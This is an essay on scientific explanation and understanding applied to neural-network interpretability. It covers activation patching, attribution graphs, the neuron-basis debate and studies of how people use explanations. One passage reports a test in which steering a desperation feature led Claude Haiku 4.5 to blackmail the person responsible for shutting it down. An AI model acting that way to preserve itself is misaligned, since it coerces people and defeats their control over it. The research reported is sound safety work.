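The rule that the car won't start below 20 ampere-hours gives the mechanic only the charge to change, while the trace through the parts gives the mechanic something to change at every step. If the solenoid clicks but the motor stays still, the mechanic can bypass the solenoid's contacts by joining its two heavy terminals with a thick cable. If the motor then turns, the contacts are at fault. The trace also helps the mechanic predict side effects. A 24-volt battery would turn a sluggish motor faster, but it would also feed the car's computer, which runs on 12 volts and may be destroyed.

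People can control things without knowing how they work. Doctors prescribed aspirin for about seventy years before John Vane showed, in 1971, that it blocks the production of prostaglandins, substances involved in pain and inflammation. By Woodward's test, knowing that the tablet changed the headache was enough. Knowing the mechanism became useful when people wanted to get rid of a side effect. Prostaglandins also protect the stomach lining, so aspirin can cause ulcers. Researchers later found that the body makes prostaglandins with two enzymes, one of which matters more in inflammation, and companies developed drugs that mainly blocked that one. These were easier on the stomach, but in 2004 Merck withdrew one of them, Vioxx, because it raised the risk of heart attacks. The explanation used to design the drugs correctly described the enzyme's role in inflammation but omitted its role in blood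 vessels.

In *Are More Details Better?* (2020), Craver and Kaplan argue that adding details of a mechanism improves an explanation only if those details are relevant. Michael Strevens, in *Depth* (2008), removes every detail that makes no difference to whether the event being explained occurs. In an explanation of why a car won't start, for example, "the battery held 10 ampere-hours" becomes "the battery held less than 20 ampere-hours", and the explanation now covers every car whose battery is below that level.

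The two views conflict much less once we know the task. A mechanic who replaces whole starter motors needs no detail below the level of the motor, while a workshop that rebuilds them needs to know about brushes and windings. Repairers need detail only down to the smallest part they can replace or adjust. But Strevens's rule needs a wider explanandum when someone is going to intervene. An explanation of the inflammation alone could leave out the blood vessels because they made no difference to it, even though they mattered a great deal to the patients.

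This stopping point doesn't help with a neural network, because anyone who has the weights can adjust every one of them. Researchers therefore have to choose a level at which to describe the parts, and they disagree about which one.

### What makes an account of a network mechanistic

Ayonrinde and Jaburi define mechanistic interpretability by the explanations it produces. These must be causal-mechanistic and falsifiable, which Ayonrinde and Jaburi require of any good explanation. They must also be model-level, meaning about the network itself, and ontic, meaning that they refer to things that exist in the network, whether or not a listener finds the explanation clear.

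A probe alone doesn't give a causal-mechanistic explanation, because it may read from the activations a property that the network never uses. In their survey of the field, *Understanding AI from the Inside*, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) likewise urge caution about what to conclude from the mere presence of information in a network.

The field's definition rests on a distinction between behavioural and explanatory faithfulness. An explanation is behaviourally faithful if it gives the same outputs as the model, and explanatorily faithful if its steps also match the model's internal steps. Suppose a device adds up the whole numbers from 1 to n and can't store any number above 9,999. One explanation is that it keeps a running total, and another is that it multiplies n by n + 1 and halves the result. Both give the right output for every n up to 99. For n = 100, the running total ends at 5,050,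 which the device can store, but the product is 10,100, which it can't. If the device multiplies, someone who had checked the first 99 outputs and believed it kept a running total would not expect the failure and would look for its cause in the wrong place.

In Ayonrinde and Jaburi's formal definition, an explanation is explanatorily faithful over a range of inputs to the extent that the activations it implies at each layer closely match the model's own. The definition doesn't specify how close the match must be. Behavioural faithfulness can be enough for a forecaster who stays within the tested range, but not for someone repairing the model, because the repair changes an internal step.

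### Activation patching

Activation patching applies Woodward's test to a network. Researchers take two prompts that differ in one respect, copy an activation from one run into the other, and measure how the output changes. For example, given the prompt "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", a language model scores every possible next word. Researchers can measure its preference for "Mary" over "John" as the score for "Mary" minus the score for "John".

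1. Run the model on this clean prompt and store its activations. Suppose the difference is 3.0, in favour of "Mary".
2. Run it on a corrupted prompt in which Mary gives the drink. Suppose the difference is now −1.0, in favour of "John".
3. Run the corrupted prompt again, but replace the activation of one component with the value stored from the clean run, and let the model compute everything after it as usual. Suppose the difference rises to 2.0.

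The share of the original preference that this one replacement restores is

recovery = (patched − corrupted) / (clean − corrupted) = (2.0 − (−1.0)) / (3.0 − (−1.0)) = 3.0 / 4.0 = 0.75.

A recovery of 0 means that the replacement didn't change the preference, and 1 means that it restored the preference completely. Recovery can also be negative or greater than 1, and the values for different components don't have to add up to 1, so a recovery of 0.75 doesn't mean that the component produces three quarters of the preference.

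The corrupted prompt serves as van Fraassen's contrast class. Here both prompts mention the same two people, so patching finds components that carry information about which name occurs twice. If the corrupted prompt were about Anna and Peter, patching would also find components that carry the names themselves. Two teams that choose different corrupted prompts can report different components as important without disagreeing about the model.

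Researchers can also work in the other direction, by copying corrupted activations into the clean run to see what breaks. The two directions answer different questions when parts work together:

| How two parts combine | Restore one in the corrupted run | Break one in the clean run |
|---|---|---|
| Either is enough | Full recovery | No loss |
| Both are needed | No recovery | Full loss |

Restoring components will miss parts that work in pairs, and breaking them will miss parts that have a substitute, so a researcher needs to do both.

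### From circuits to attribution graphs

In *Interpretability in the Wild*, Wang and colleagues (2023) used a form of patching to find the circuit that GPT-2 small, a 2019 language model, uses to complete sentences like the one about Mary and John. The model has 144 attention heads, the components that move information between words, and the circuit includes 26 of them, in seven groups. Some detect that "John" occurs twice. Others pass this information to the end of the sentence and make the "name mover" heads attend less to "John". The name movers then copy the remaining name into the output. In the full model, the right name's score exceeded the wrong one's by 3.56 on average. When the researchers replaced the activations of everything outside the circuit with averages, the difference was 3.11, or 87 per cent of the original.

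That took a lot of work for one kind of sentence in a small model. In 2025, *Circuit Tracing*, by Ameisen and colleagues at Anthropic, introduced attribution graphs, which partly automate the work. The method replaces part of the model with a relative of the sparse autoencoder, whose features are easier to name, and then draws a graph for a single prompt. The nodes are the active features, and an arrow shows how much one feature contributed to another. Suppose a feature for "say Austin" receives a total input of 1.5. If a "Texas" feature has an activation of 2 and a connection of strength 0.6, it supplies 2 × 0.6 = 1.2 of that, or 80 per cent.

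The companion paper, *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, uses this method to trace how Claude 3.5 Haiku names the capital of the state containing Dallas. The graph runs from "Dallas" to "Texas" and then to "Austin". When the researchers swapped the "Texas" features for "California" ones, the model answered "Sacramento", so the middle step affected the output. They reported that the graphs gave satisfying insight for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried. Each graph covers a single prompt and describes the replacement model, which can differ from the original.

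Labels for features can mislead too. Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2026), a set of informal notes, describes two features that become active when a model has to name the colour of grass in one word. Both respond to text about green, and both make green-related words more likely. Inhibiting the first changes the answer to "Red", while inhibiting the second has no effect on the answer. The second feature connects mainly to features for writing colours as hexadecimal codes. When the researchers asked for the hex value of green, inhibiting this feature changed the answer from 00FF00 to 0000FF (blue).

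The researchers then tested whether a feature's connections help predict if it will affect the model's answer. They collected ten groups of three to five similar-looking features, each with only one feature that affected the answer to a given prompt, and asked Claude Opus 4.7 to rank the features in each group. A score of 0 means that it always ranked the right feature first, and random guessing would score about 0.5. Claude scored 0.457 when it saw only the texts that most activate each feature, and 0.355 when it also saw the words each feature promotes and its downstream connections. The added information improved the ranking, but ten groups is a small sample, and anyone who wants to control the model still has to try the intervention.

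A more serious case involved features related to desperation. In the test scenario, an AI assistant can avoid being shut down by blackmailing the person responsible. Claude Haiku 4.5 generally recognizes the scenario as a test and refuses. Strengthening one of the desperation features made it choose blackmail, while strengthening the other candidates had no effect. A team that relied on labels to choose a feature to monitor could easily have chosen a useless one.

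A successful intervention doesn't establish what a direction in the activations represents. In *Do Not Rely on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, Hewitt (2026) trained one vector that steers a model towards a different task at each of four strengths. Hewitt also trained two vectors that each steer towards their own task but, when added together, steer towards an unrelated one. An engineer who has tested a direction at one strength can't assume that doubling it gives more of the same effect, or that two adjustments that are safe separately are also safe together.

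### Rival circuits and hidden backups

More than one explanation can also fit the same network. Suppose a network answers yes when exactly one of two switches is on. It might compute "at least one is on, and not both", or "the first is on without the second, or the second without the first". Both give the same answers for all four settings of the switches. Statisticians call a question non-identifiable when the evidence can't single out one answer. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (2025), Méloux, Maniu and colleagues examined networks small enough to search thoroughly. They found that several circuits could reproduce the same behaviour, that a single circuit could have several interpretations, and that several algorithms could pass causal tests on the same network.

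In *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability*, Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues (2025) think this is critical to understanding why interpretability research is prone to false discoveries, such as plausible explanations of random networks. They propose treating an explanation as a statistical estimate. Researchers would state how uncertain it is and test it against specific alternatives, instead of only checking whether it fits.

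Ayonrinde and Jaburi argue that each network has one ideal explanation of its behaviour in terms of its learned internal structure. They may be right, but that doesn't mean current tests can find it. For control, the practical course is to look for an intervention for which the rival explanations predict different results. If the network with two switches contains a unit that detects "both are on", then silencing that unit should make the network answer yes when both are on. The second description has no such unit. If two explanations lead to the same intervention and predict the same side effects, the engineer can go ahead without choosing between them.

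Backup components create the opposite problem by making a real cause seem to do nothing. When Wang and colleagues switched off the name mover heads, the right name's lead fell by only about 5 per cent, because other heads that had contributed little before took over. By the simplest version of the interventionist test, the name movers would hardly count as causes. Woodward's definition can still count them as causes, because switching them off changes the output once the backups are off too. But the researcher has to know which backups to hold fixed, and there are many possible combinations. GPT-2 small has 10,296 pairs of heads and 487,344 triples, and current models have far more parts.

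Facts in larger models seem to have a similar redundancy. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, found that making a model get a fact wrong usually requires changing many neurons, and that these neurons generally represent concepts related to the fact. Someone who wants to remove the fact therefore has many neurons to change, but may at least be able to recognise them.

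### Are single neurons legible?

In this debate, neurons are the units in the transformer layers that process each word, or piece of a word, between the attention steps. They would be the most convenient parts to work with because they are already in the network. For years most researchers doubted that they were the right parts, because a single neuron often responds to things that seem unrelated. The most famous example is a neuron in the image model InceptionV1 that responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. The leading explanation was superposition, the idea that a network with more concepts than neurons uses the same neurons to represent unrelated concepts. On this view, researchers first have to separate the concepts with a sparse autoencoder or a similar tool.

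Nick Cammarata, who works at the AI start-up Goodfire, helped to produce this evidence, but his October 2026 essay *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* argues that the field misread it. He now thinks the famous neuron responded to a V shape that cats and cars share, according to *Media Monitor*'s (2026) summary of an article in MIT Technology Review.

In another well-known case, a network seemed to store a car feature across a set of dog neurons for later layers to recover. Cammarata now reports that no later neuron uses that combination. If so, the pattern is like the dashboard lights, a result of the mechanism rather than part of it.

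He also retrained InceptionV1 with later improvements to its architecture, without changing its size or training data. Almost none of the neurons in the original's last layer were easy to interpret, compared with 99 to 100 per cent in the improved versions. His evidence for language models is a set of preliminary audits of Qwen3-32B. Their unit is the "neuron pole", because a neuron can have one role when its activation is positive and another when it is negative. Roughly 90 per cent of poles had one main job, about 7 per cent had two related jobs, and 2 to 4 per cent were not yet understood. Many neurons that seemed mixed had started with one concept and extended to related ones. For example, one that detected the letters "iy" came to detect "diy" and then "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy".

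Cammarata calls his essay a working hypothesis and says the 90 per cent figure depends on what counts as one job and on how many weak activations a researcher includes. A few weeks later, his colleagues Tigges, Kowal and others (2026) published more measurements in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*. They studied Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model, which sends each token (a word or piece of a word) to a few of its many sub-networks. When they switched off the weakest 92.2 per cent of the neuron activations in the chosen sub-networks, the model's prediction error rose by 2.9 per cent. They also had AI agents write a short description of each neuron. Using these descriptions, a second model could distinguish passages that activate a neuron from random text with 95 per cent accuracy. They acknowledge that some neurons do have unrelated jobs.

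These results are useful, but they are easier to achieve than they sound. Random text is an undemanding comparison, because text about Colorado is easier to tell apart from a recipe than from text about Utah. An average rise of 2.9 per cent could also hide a large loss on a rare kind of text, and rare behaviour is often what safety researchers most want to control. In *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, testingthewaters (2026) asks which prompts Goodfire used and suggests trying gibberish, malicious prompts and patterns that the model can learn only from the prompt. The writer adds that an explanation should tell us more about the model's behaviour than reading the prompt does.

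Other critics doubted the larger claim. According to *Media Monitor*, Chris Potts of Stanford University said the essay was little more than a hunch. Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center estimated that people understand less than 0.01 per cent of a leading model's internals. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind found the work interesting but did not think it significantly changed the overall picture. Cammarata conceded that some readers had taken his claims too far and that it was still unclear how much combinations of neurons matter.

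Hilton's figure and Cammarata's could both be roughly right, because they measure different things. Cammarata counts parts whose job someone can name. A mechanism also includes the way its parts are organised, and a person who can name every part of a dismantled car can't yet say why it wouldn't start. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, posted under the pseudonym inneratom-ai (2026), gives some idea of how much organisation there is, based on tests of 23 open models that were each allowed the same 2.9 per cent rise in error. In the Gemma 3 family, the share of neurons a model had to keep for each token fell from 37.9 per cent in the smallest model to 21.5 per cent in the largest, but the number kept rose from about 14,000 to about 286,000.

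Nobody can follow 286,000 labelled parts for a single token, but an account of one behaviour may need far fewer, since most of what the model does on a token is irrelevant to the question. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, traced circuits through neurons months before the essay and found that neurons are as sparse a set of parts as the features of sparse autoencoders. inneratom-ai measured only how many neurons a model needs, so their results don't test the claim that 90 per cent have one main job, which they plan to test next.

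The connections between neurons may be harder to interpret than the neurons themselves. A transformer's layers pass information to one another by adding to a shared list of numbers, the residual stream, which has far fewer entries than the whole model has neurons. Linsefors (2026), in *I don't expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, expects concepts to share space in this stream, where the need for compression is greater, but not in the neurons. Turner, Wu and Batson (2026), in *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model*, think that neurons do mix concepts, but they also point out that even if every part were perfectly clear, the narrow stream would make the weights show strong connections between parts that never interact in practice. So even if Cammarata's critics are wrong about neurons, they could still be right that most of the mechanism is unexplained.

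The evidence that neurons are useful for control is better than the evidence that they make whole models intelligible. Shone and Dunlap found that a neuron added two unrelated concepts to the model's output at once in about 1 per cent or fewer of the cases they sampled. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, they chose neurons by what activates them and what they contribute, and steered models about as well as trained methods do. The neurons also helped an auditor find hidden behaviours in fine-tuned models. They were usually worse at detecting harmful text than classifiers trained on labelled examples, but that is a prediction task, which doesn't require identifying a cause.

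Shone and Dunlap also examined unlearning, a repair in which developers train a model to lose hazardous knowledge, in this case about cyberattacks. After successful unlearning, the model scores worse on questions about the subject. But most of the methods they tested appear to hide the knowledge rather than remove it, and they used the neurons to help show how. A low score is enough for someone who only needs the model to fail that test, but a developer about to publish the weights needs to know whether the knowledge is still there, because other people will be able to change the weights too.

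## Explaining so that a person understands

People usually explain things so that somebody will understand them. But a correct account of the starter circuit doesn't help a driver who doesn't know that the battery turns the engine over. The explanation itself doesn't seem to be at fault, since a mechanic would find it good.

### Hempel's puzzle

Hempel's writings contain a clear version of this problem. Hu (2021), in *Hempel on scientific understanding*, attributes three claims to him:

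- Whether a person understands something from an explanation depends on that person's beliefs and abilities.
- Whether a scientific explanation is good does not depend on anyone's beliefs or abilities, just as a mathematical proof is valid or invalid whoever reads it.
- The goal of scientific explanation is understanding, so a good explanation is one that provides it.

Any two of these claims can be true together, but all three seem to conflict. Suppose somebody explains that a baby has Down's syndrome because her cells have three copies of chromosome 21, and every baby with three copies has the syndrome. A nurse understands this, but someone who has never heard of chromosomes doesn't. By the third claim, the explanation is good for the nurse and bad for the other person, which the second claim rules out.

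The philosopher J. D. Trout concluded that Hempel was inconsistent. Henk de Regt, also a philosopher, thought that Hempel didn't hold the third claim, because Hempel equated scientific understanding with having an explanation. Hu disagrees with both. Hempel described understanding as the insight a person has when they see an event as a case of a general pattern, and so see that it was to be expected. This insight is a state of mind, while an explanation is a set of sentences, so understanding can be the goal of an explanation.

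Hu's solution distinguishes an ideal goal from a practical one. The ideal goal is to give understanding to ideal scientists, who can tell whether each statement in an explanation is true, see whether the conclusion follows, and apply the laws to other cases. They also start out puzzled by the question. An explanation is objectively good if it would give them understanding, and what works for one of them works for all. The practical goal is to give understanding to real people, who differ from one another.

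This makes the three claims consistent, though Hu grants that Hempel never drew the distinction himself. One odd result is that a record of every multiplication in a language model might explain the model's answer very well, if ideal scientists can follow a deduction of any length. Hu also defends calculating a flagpole's height from its shadow as a non-causal explanation, which many philosophers would count against the proposal.

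Hempel's example of a melted teaspoon better illustrates the practical goal. A friend says that his teaspoon melted in a cup of hot punch, and the listener asks how that was possible. The listener probably believes that no metal melts at such a low temperature. A good answer corrects that belief by explaining that some alloys do, and that the spoon was made of one. A metallurgist would need to be told only what the spoon was made of. The listener's beliefs determine which facts the answer has to include, but the facts themselves are the same for every listener.

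### Knowing an explanation and grasping it

Strevens (2024), in *Grasp and Scientific Understanding*, starts from the view that to understand why something happens is to grasp a correct explanation of it. Some students know a correct explanation without fully grasping it. One of his examples concerns models of animal populations, which often assume that the animals mate at random. Real animals seldom do, so biologists make the model's answers more accurate by replacing the true population with a smaller number, the effective population. For a herd with 10 breeding males and 90 breeding females, a standard formula gives an effective population of 4 × 10 × 90 / (10 + 90) = 36, which means the herd loses genetic variety by chance about as fast as 36 animals mating at random.

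A student who has memorised the formulas and when to use each one will get 36 and predict the loss correctly. The student learned the method from a reliable teacher, so this is knowledge by most standards. But the student can't say why the number isn't 100. Memorising a definition of effective population wouldn't necessarily help, because a student can also recite a definition without understanding it.

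Strevens proposes that people grasp a property to the extent that they can recognise instances of it. Dog owners can understand an explanation of dogs' sense of smell without a theory of what makes an animal a dog, because they can recognise dogs. To grasp a whole explanation, a person has to recognise its parts and how they fit together. Physics students who have practised with blocks on slopes, for instance, may always draw the force of the slope on the block correctly, but omit or misplace it when the set-up is new.

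Kareem Khalifa doubts that grasping is anything special. In *Understanding, Explanation, and Scientific Knowledge* (2017), he argues that understanding is knowledge of explanations and comes in degrees. People understand an event better when they know more of its correct explanations and how these are related. They also understand it better when their knowledge is more like that of a scientist who compares rival explanations before accepting one. On his account, someone who merely believes an approximately correct explanation, such as a driver who accepts a mechanic's explanation, has minimal understanding.

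Khalifa thinks that anyone who believes an explanation can answer some questions about what would happen if things were different. In a review of Khalifa's book, De Regt and Höhl object that a student can believe a professor's explanation of an electric circuit and have no idea what would happen if a resistor replaced one of the LEDs. Their objection seems right, and such cases are common. Someone can also know from a computer-checked proof that a theorem is true without being able to say what would change if one of its assumptions were weaker.

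In *Understanding Scientific Understanding* (2017), De Regt makes skill central to understanding. He argues that scientists understand a phenomenon when they have an explanation that is consistent, fits the observations, and is based on a theory intelligible to them. A theory is intelligible to scientists if they can see its characteristic consequences without exact calculation. For example, someone who pictures a gas as a crowd of moving particles can tell at once that heating a sealed can will raise the pressure inside. De Regt argues from the history of physics that scientists with different skills have needed different aids, such as pictures or mechanical models. A reviewer objected that stories invented to fit the facts might also meet De Regt's conditions for understanding.

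### Useful simplifications

In *Scientific understanding* (2015), de Regt argues that intelligibility, rather than truth, is the crucial condition for understanding. Catherine Elgin, probably the best-known defender of the idea that falsehoods can contribute to understanding, calls the helpful ones "felicitous falsehoods". A review of her book *True Enough* gives the example of astronomers who calculate the motion of planets as if each planet were a single point. *Models as Felicitous Falsehoods* (Elgin, 2022) argues that we should leave some truths out, because too much information hides the patterns we want to see. On her view, even an omniscient God who wanted to understand the patterns in population biology would do well to use idealised models. Unlike van Fraassen's omniscient being, which had no explanations because it had no interests, Elgin's God has an interest in seeing the patterns.

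Khalifa replies that understanding requires an explanation that is at least approximately true. By this standard, Joseph Priestley, who explained burning by the release of a substance called phlogiston, was at best on the right track. De Regt and Höhl find this too strict because scientists have had to abandon many successful theories. If they have to abandon the current ones too, Khalifa's standard may imply that nobody today has scientific understanding.

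Páez (2019), in *The Pragmatic Turn in Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)*, applies Elgin's idea to AI. He thinks nobody can give a true causal explanation of a neural network's decision, because the causes are too many and too entangled. In his view, researchers should therefore aim for understanding and use simple models that approximate the network, such as decision trees. Such a model has to fit the network closely enough, come with a clear account of where it fails, and be comprehensible to its users.

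The claim about causal explanation was too strong. Researchers have since used activation patching to trace real causes inside networks, such as the circuit in GPT-2 small that completes sentences about Mary and John. But most people who deal with a model's decisions have no use for a list of attention heads, so there is still good reason to simplify explanations for them.

Páez compares such stand-ins to an underground railway map, which distorts distances but shows the right lines, stations and interchanges. A passenger can use it to work out where to change if a line closes, but one who measures the map to decide whether to walk may underestimate how far it is. The false distances do no harm as long as nobody relies on them, and understanding the map includes knowing that they are unreliable.

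The mechanic's story about overheating headlights is worse than the map because it is wrong about what the breakdown depends on, so it fails for any light that stays cool. So whether a simplification is acceptable depends on what the listener is likely to ask later.

### Asking what would happen if

In *The Illusion of Depth of Understanding in Science*, Ylikoski (2009) treats understanding as an ability rather than a feeling or a mental picture. People show it when they control something, predict what it will do or explain it to others. They understand it better the more situations they can handle, and the answers they give matter more than how they arrive at them.

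One practical test of understanding is to ask questions whose answers follow from the explanation but are not stated in it. Páez describes a person who has often heard that greenhouse gases warm the Earth, and so knows why the planet is warming, but can't say how a volcanic eruption as large as Krakatoa's would affect temperatures.

For the driver whose headlights drained the battery, three questions would reveal a good deal. The interior light in this example draws 0.4 amperes.

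| What if you had left... | Right answer | What a wrong answer suggests |
|---|---|---|
| the headlights on for one hour, not five? | The car starts, with 50 ampere-hours left. | The driver thinks that any use of the lights flattens the battery. |
| the headlights on for five hours with the engine running? | The car starts, because the engine recharges the battery. | The driver missed where the charge comes from. |
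| only the interior light on for two weeks? | The car doesn't start: 0.4 × 336 hours is about 134 ampere-hours, more than the battery holds. | The driver blames the headlights themselves, or their heat. |

The driver only needs to get the direction right, not do the arithmetic. There is also no point in asking a driver what happens if the solenoid sticks, though it would be fair to ask an apprentice mechanic. It also helps to ask a question that the explanation can't answer, such as whether an old battery would survive one hour of headlights in a hard frost. A driver who says "I don't know, it depends on the battery" understands the explanation better than one who confidently says yes.

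Fluent answers aren't enough to show that a person understands. Grimm (2005), in *Understanding as an Epistemic Goal*, describes grasping as the ability to anticipate how a change in one thing leads to a change in another. He points out that astrologers and conspiracy theorists also seem to "see" such connections. Their background beliefs are false, so the connections they see aren't there. An examiner therefore has to check answers against the world or, if they are about a neural network, against what the network does when run.

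A person who has spent an hour changing a model's inputs and watching its outputs may also predict the next output from habit, without understanding the model. Páez says such tinkering supports only weak generalisations, because real what-if reasoning draws on knowledge of how the model works. He may be too dismissive, since people usually find out how things work by experimenting. But his concern is a good reason to test people with questions unlike any case they have tried.

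### Feeling that you understand

It would be much easier to ask people whether they understand. Unfortunately, they are often wrong. In *The Misunderstood Limits of Folk Science*, the psychologists Leonid Rozenblit and Frank Keil (2002) taught participants to rate their understanding on a seven-point scale, with examples of shallow, partial and deep understanding. According to the summary in *Understanding, fast and shallow*, the experiment then went as follows:

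1. Participants rated how well they understood the workings of 48 things, such as a zip and a can opener.
2. They wrote a step-by-step explanation of four of them.
3. They answered a question about each that required an understanding of the mechanism.
4. They read an expert's explanation.

Participants re-rated their original understanding after each stage. Ylikoski reports that the ratings fell strongly each time, and that many participants were shocked by how little they knew. Rozenblit and Keil called this overestimation the illusion of explanatory depth.

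People were much better at judging their knowledge of facts, such as capital cities, and of film plots and procedures such as cooking pasta. The lower ratings are therefore probably not due only to ordinary overconfidence or to a hard test making people modest. But Meyers and colleagues (2023) found in *Broad effects of shallow understanding* that trying to explain one thing can also expose the illusion about something unrelated. Some of the drop may therefore come from learning how hard explaining is in general, rather than from discovering that one can't explain a zip.

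Rozenblit and Keil suggested several reasons why people overestimate how well they understand things. While looking at an object, people can see how its parts relate, and they mistake what they see for something they know. They understand what a part such as the brakes is for, and feel that they also understand its components, such as the brake lines and pads. They can't easily tell when an explanation is complete. And they seldom have to explain things, so they rarely find out that they can't. *Subjective Understanding is Reduced by Mechanistic Framing* adds that people may confuse knowing how to operate a device with knowing its mechanism. For example, someone who asks how a wireless speaker works usually wants to know which button to press.

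A researcher looking at a labelled diagram of a neural network is exposed to most of these causes. Ylikoski argues that scientists are no safer from the illusion than anyone else. Journals have detailed rules for reporting data and methods but none for explanations, and scientists constantly rely on colleagues whose work they aren't competent to judge. *Illusions of Understanding in the Sciences* predicts that the illusion will grow as information becomes easier to get from outside sources, including AI, because people tend to feel they know whatever they can easily look up.

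An explanation can also feel better because of material that explains nothing. In *The Seductive Allure of Neuroscience Explanations* (2008), Deena Weisberg and colleagues asked people to rate explanations of psychological findings, such as the finding that people who know a fact overestimate how many others know it. The good explanation was that they have trouble switching to another person's point of view. The bad one was that they make more mistakes when judging other people's knowledge, which only repeats the finding. For some participants, the explanations began with a statement that brain scans pointed to circuits in the frontal lobe, which added nothing to either one.

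The study covered 81 novices, 22 students in a neuroscience class and 48 experts. All three groups rated good explanations above bad ones. Adding irrelevant material about brain scans made the bad explanations more satisfying to the novices and students, but not to the experts. The experts liked the good explanations less with this material.

Later results are less tidy. Väth, von Petersdorff and colleagues (2024), in *Replicating the ‘seductive allure of neuroscience explanations’ effect in a classroom experiment*, report ratings that 887 students in Göttingen gave between 2008 and 2022 to explanations of the same finding. Each student rated one version, from −2 to 2:

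| Explanation | Without neuroscience | With neuroscience |
|---|---|---|
| Good | 0.83 | 0.28 |
| Bad | −0.04 | 0.07 |

Here the brain scans mostly undermined the good explanation. But in an online study with 430 people and 18 findings, Väth and colleagues found the original pattern, in which neuroscience raised ratings mainly among people with less expertise. People also rated good explanations only slightly higher than bad ones, which may be more worrying. Väth and colleagues cite a meta-analysis of 60 experiments with about 13,800 participants, which found a mild but reliable effect among laypeople.

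People prefer explanations that mention neuroscience, and according to *People's explanatory preferences for scientific phenomena*, they also prefer ones that are longer, cite more causes or attach an empty label to the thing being explained. A company that picked its explanations by customer satisfaction could easily end up with long ones full of jargon.

### What people do with explanations of models

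Some researchers have measured what people can do with an explanation of a model, not just how much they like it. *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (2021), an early landmark by Forough Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues, reports experiments with 3,800 participants. A simple model predicted the prices of apartments in New York, and participants used its predictions to make their own. The model used either two or eight facts about each apartment. Some participants saw how much weight it gave each fact, while others saw only the prediction.

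People who saw the weights of the two-fact model were better at anticipating its predictions, so they passed a version of the what-if test. But they didn't follow those predictions more closely when that would have helped them. Participants who could see a model's weights were also worse at noticing and correcting its large mistakes. One mistake concerned an apartment with one bedroom and three bathrooms, where the usual price of a bathroom doesn't make sense. The researchers suspected that the extra numbers distracted people from how unusual the apartment was. Evidently, testing whether people understand how a model works can't replace testing whether they notice its mistakes.

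Language models raise a similar problem because they can fluently justify almost any answer. In *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (2025), Sunnie Kim, Jennifer Wortman Vaughan and colleagues found in an experiment with 308 people that adding an explanation made participants rely more on the model's answer, whether it was right or wrong. Participants relied less on wrong answers when the model gave sources or when its explanation contradicted itself. In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (2025), Mark Steyvers and colleagues found that longer explanations made people more confident in an answer even when the extra length didn't make the answer more accurate. Their confidence matched accuracy better when the researchers changed the wording to reflect how sure the model was.

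These explanations give reasons to accept an answer but don't describe how the model reached it, and they are little help to someone deciding whether to believe it. A contradiction or a source does help, because the reader can check it.

An explanation teaches more when it addresses the alternative that the learner has in mind. Zana Buçinca and colleagues (2025), in *Contrastive Explanations That Anticipate Human Misconceptions Can Improve Human Decision-Making Skills*, compared two kinds of AI advice. One kind justified the AI's choice, and the other explained why that choice differed from the one a person would probably make. Among 628 participants, those who received the contrastive kind became better at making decisions on their own, and their decisions with the AI's help were no worse. The result fits Hempel's teaspoon and van Fraassen's contrast classes.

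### A refused phone contract

Courts have also had to decide what makes an explanation good enough. In Austria, a mobile phone company refused a customer a €10-a-month contract because Dun & Bradstreet Austria, using an automated credit assessment, had rated the customer a poor risk. Under EU data protection law, people can ask for "meaningful information about the logic involved" in such automated decisions, and the customer wanted to know what that covered.

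In case C-203/22, decided in February 2025, the EU Court of Justice reasoned from the purpose of the right to an explanation. The law lets people challenge an automated decision, and they can't do that effectively if they don't understand how it was made. The company must therefore explain the procedure and principles it actually applied, concisely and intelligibly, so that the person can understand which of their data it used and how. The Court held that neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every step would be enough.

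A formula provides the basis for a derivation, and a description of every step is close to an account of the mechanism. The Court found both inadequate for this purpose, even if they were accurate and complete, because the person who has to use the explanation couldn't follow them. It suggested that it might be enough to say how far different personal data would have led to a different result, which answers a what-if question.

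A made-up formula shows why this could help. Suppose the score is 40, plus 2 for each year at the current address, minus 15 for each unpaid bill, and the company accepts anyone with at least 45. An applicant with three years at the same address and one unpaid bill scores 40 + 6 − 15 = 31. If the company explains, "Without the unpaid bill, you would have scored 46 and we would have accepted you," the applicant knows what to dispute. If the applicant has already paid that bill, a receipt could reverse the decision.

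"If you had lived at your address for seven more years, we would have accepted you" is equally true, since the score would then have been 45, but it gives the applicant nothing to contest. An explanation in this form can therefore fail to serve its purpose. Someone has to choose the what-if question, and a company that wants to avoid complaints has a motive to choose a useless one.

The formula can still matter under the Court's ruling. If a company objects that an explanation would reveal a trade secret, it must give the disputed information to the data protection authority or a court, which weighs the two sides' interests and decides how much the customer may see. An expert at the authority may well need the formula to check that the simple explanation given to the customer is true.

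### Explanations that models write

Researchers have begun to use language models to write explanations of their own internal workings or those of other models. This is appealing because the reader needs no training and can ask follow-up questions.

An activation oracle is a language model that takes another model's activations as input and answers questions about them in ordinary language. Adam Karvonen and colleagues introduced the name in *Activation Oracles* (2025). Their oracles could recover information that further training had put into a model, even when that information was not in the prompt. On four tasks, including finding a secret word that a model had learned to hint at but not say, the best oracles matched or beat earlier methods that use the model's internals.

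Anthropic's natural language autoencoders (2026) explain an activation without needing a question. One model describes the activation in words, and a second tries to reconstruct the activation from the description alone. Training rewards the pair for accurate reconstructions, so the description has to contain much of the information in the activation.

A description can also contain invented details. Suppose a model is reading about a rabbit, and the description says "a story about a rabbit on a farm in Kent". If "rabbit" makes the reconstruction accurate and "in Kent" makes no difference, training does little to discourage the invented farm in Kent. Anthropic has warned that the descriptions sometimes include details that aren't in the text. Readers can catch these by checking the text, but false claims about what the model was planning are much harder to catch.

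A fluent description may also reflect the model that writes it more than the model it describes. In *Do Natural Language Descriptions of Model Activations Convey Privileged Information?* (2025), Millicent Li and colleagues found that methods of this kind could do well on common tests without access to the other model's activations. In controlled experiments, the descriptions often reflected information in the describing model. This is a serious problem for anyone trying to find out what information the other model contains, because a plausible answer could come from the describing model alone.

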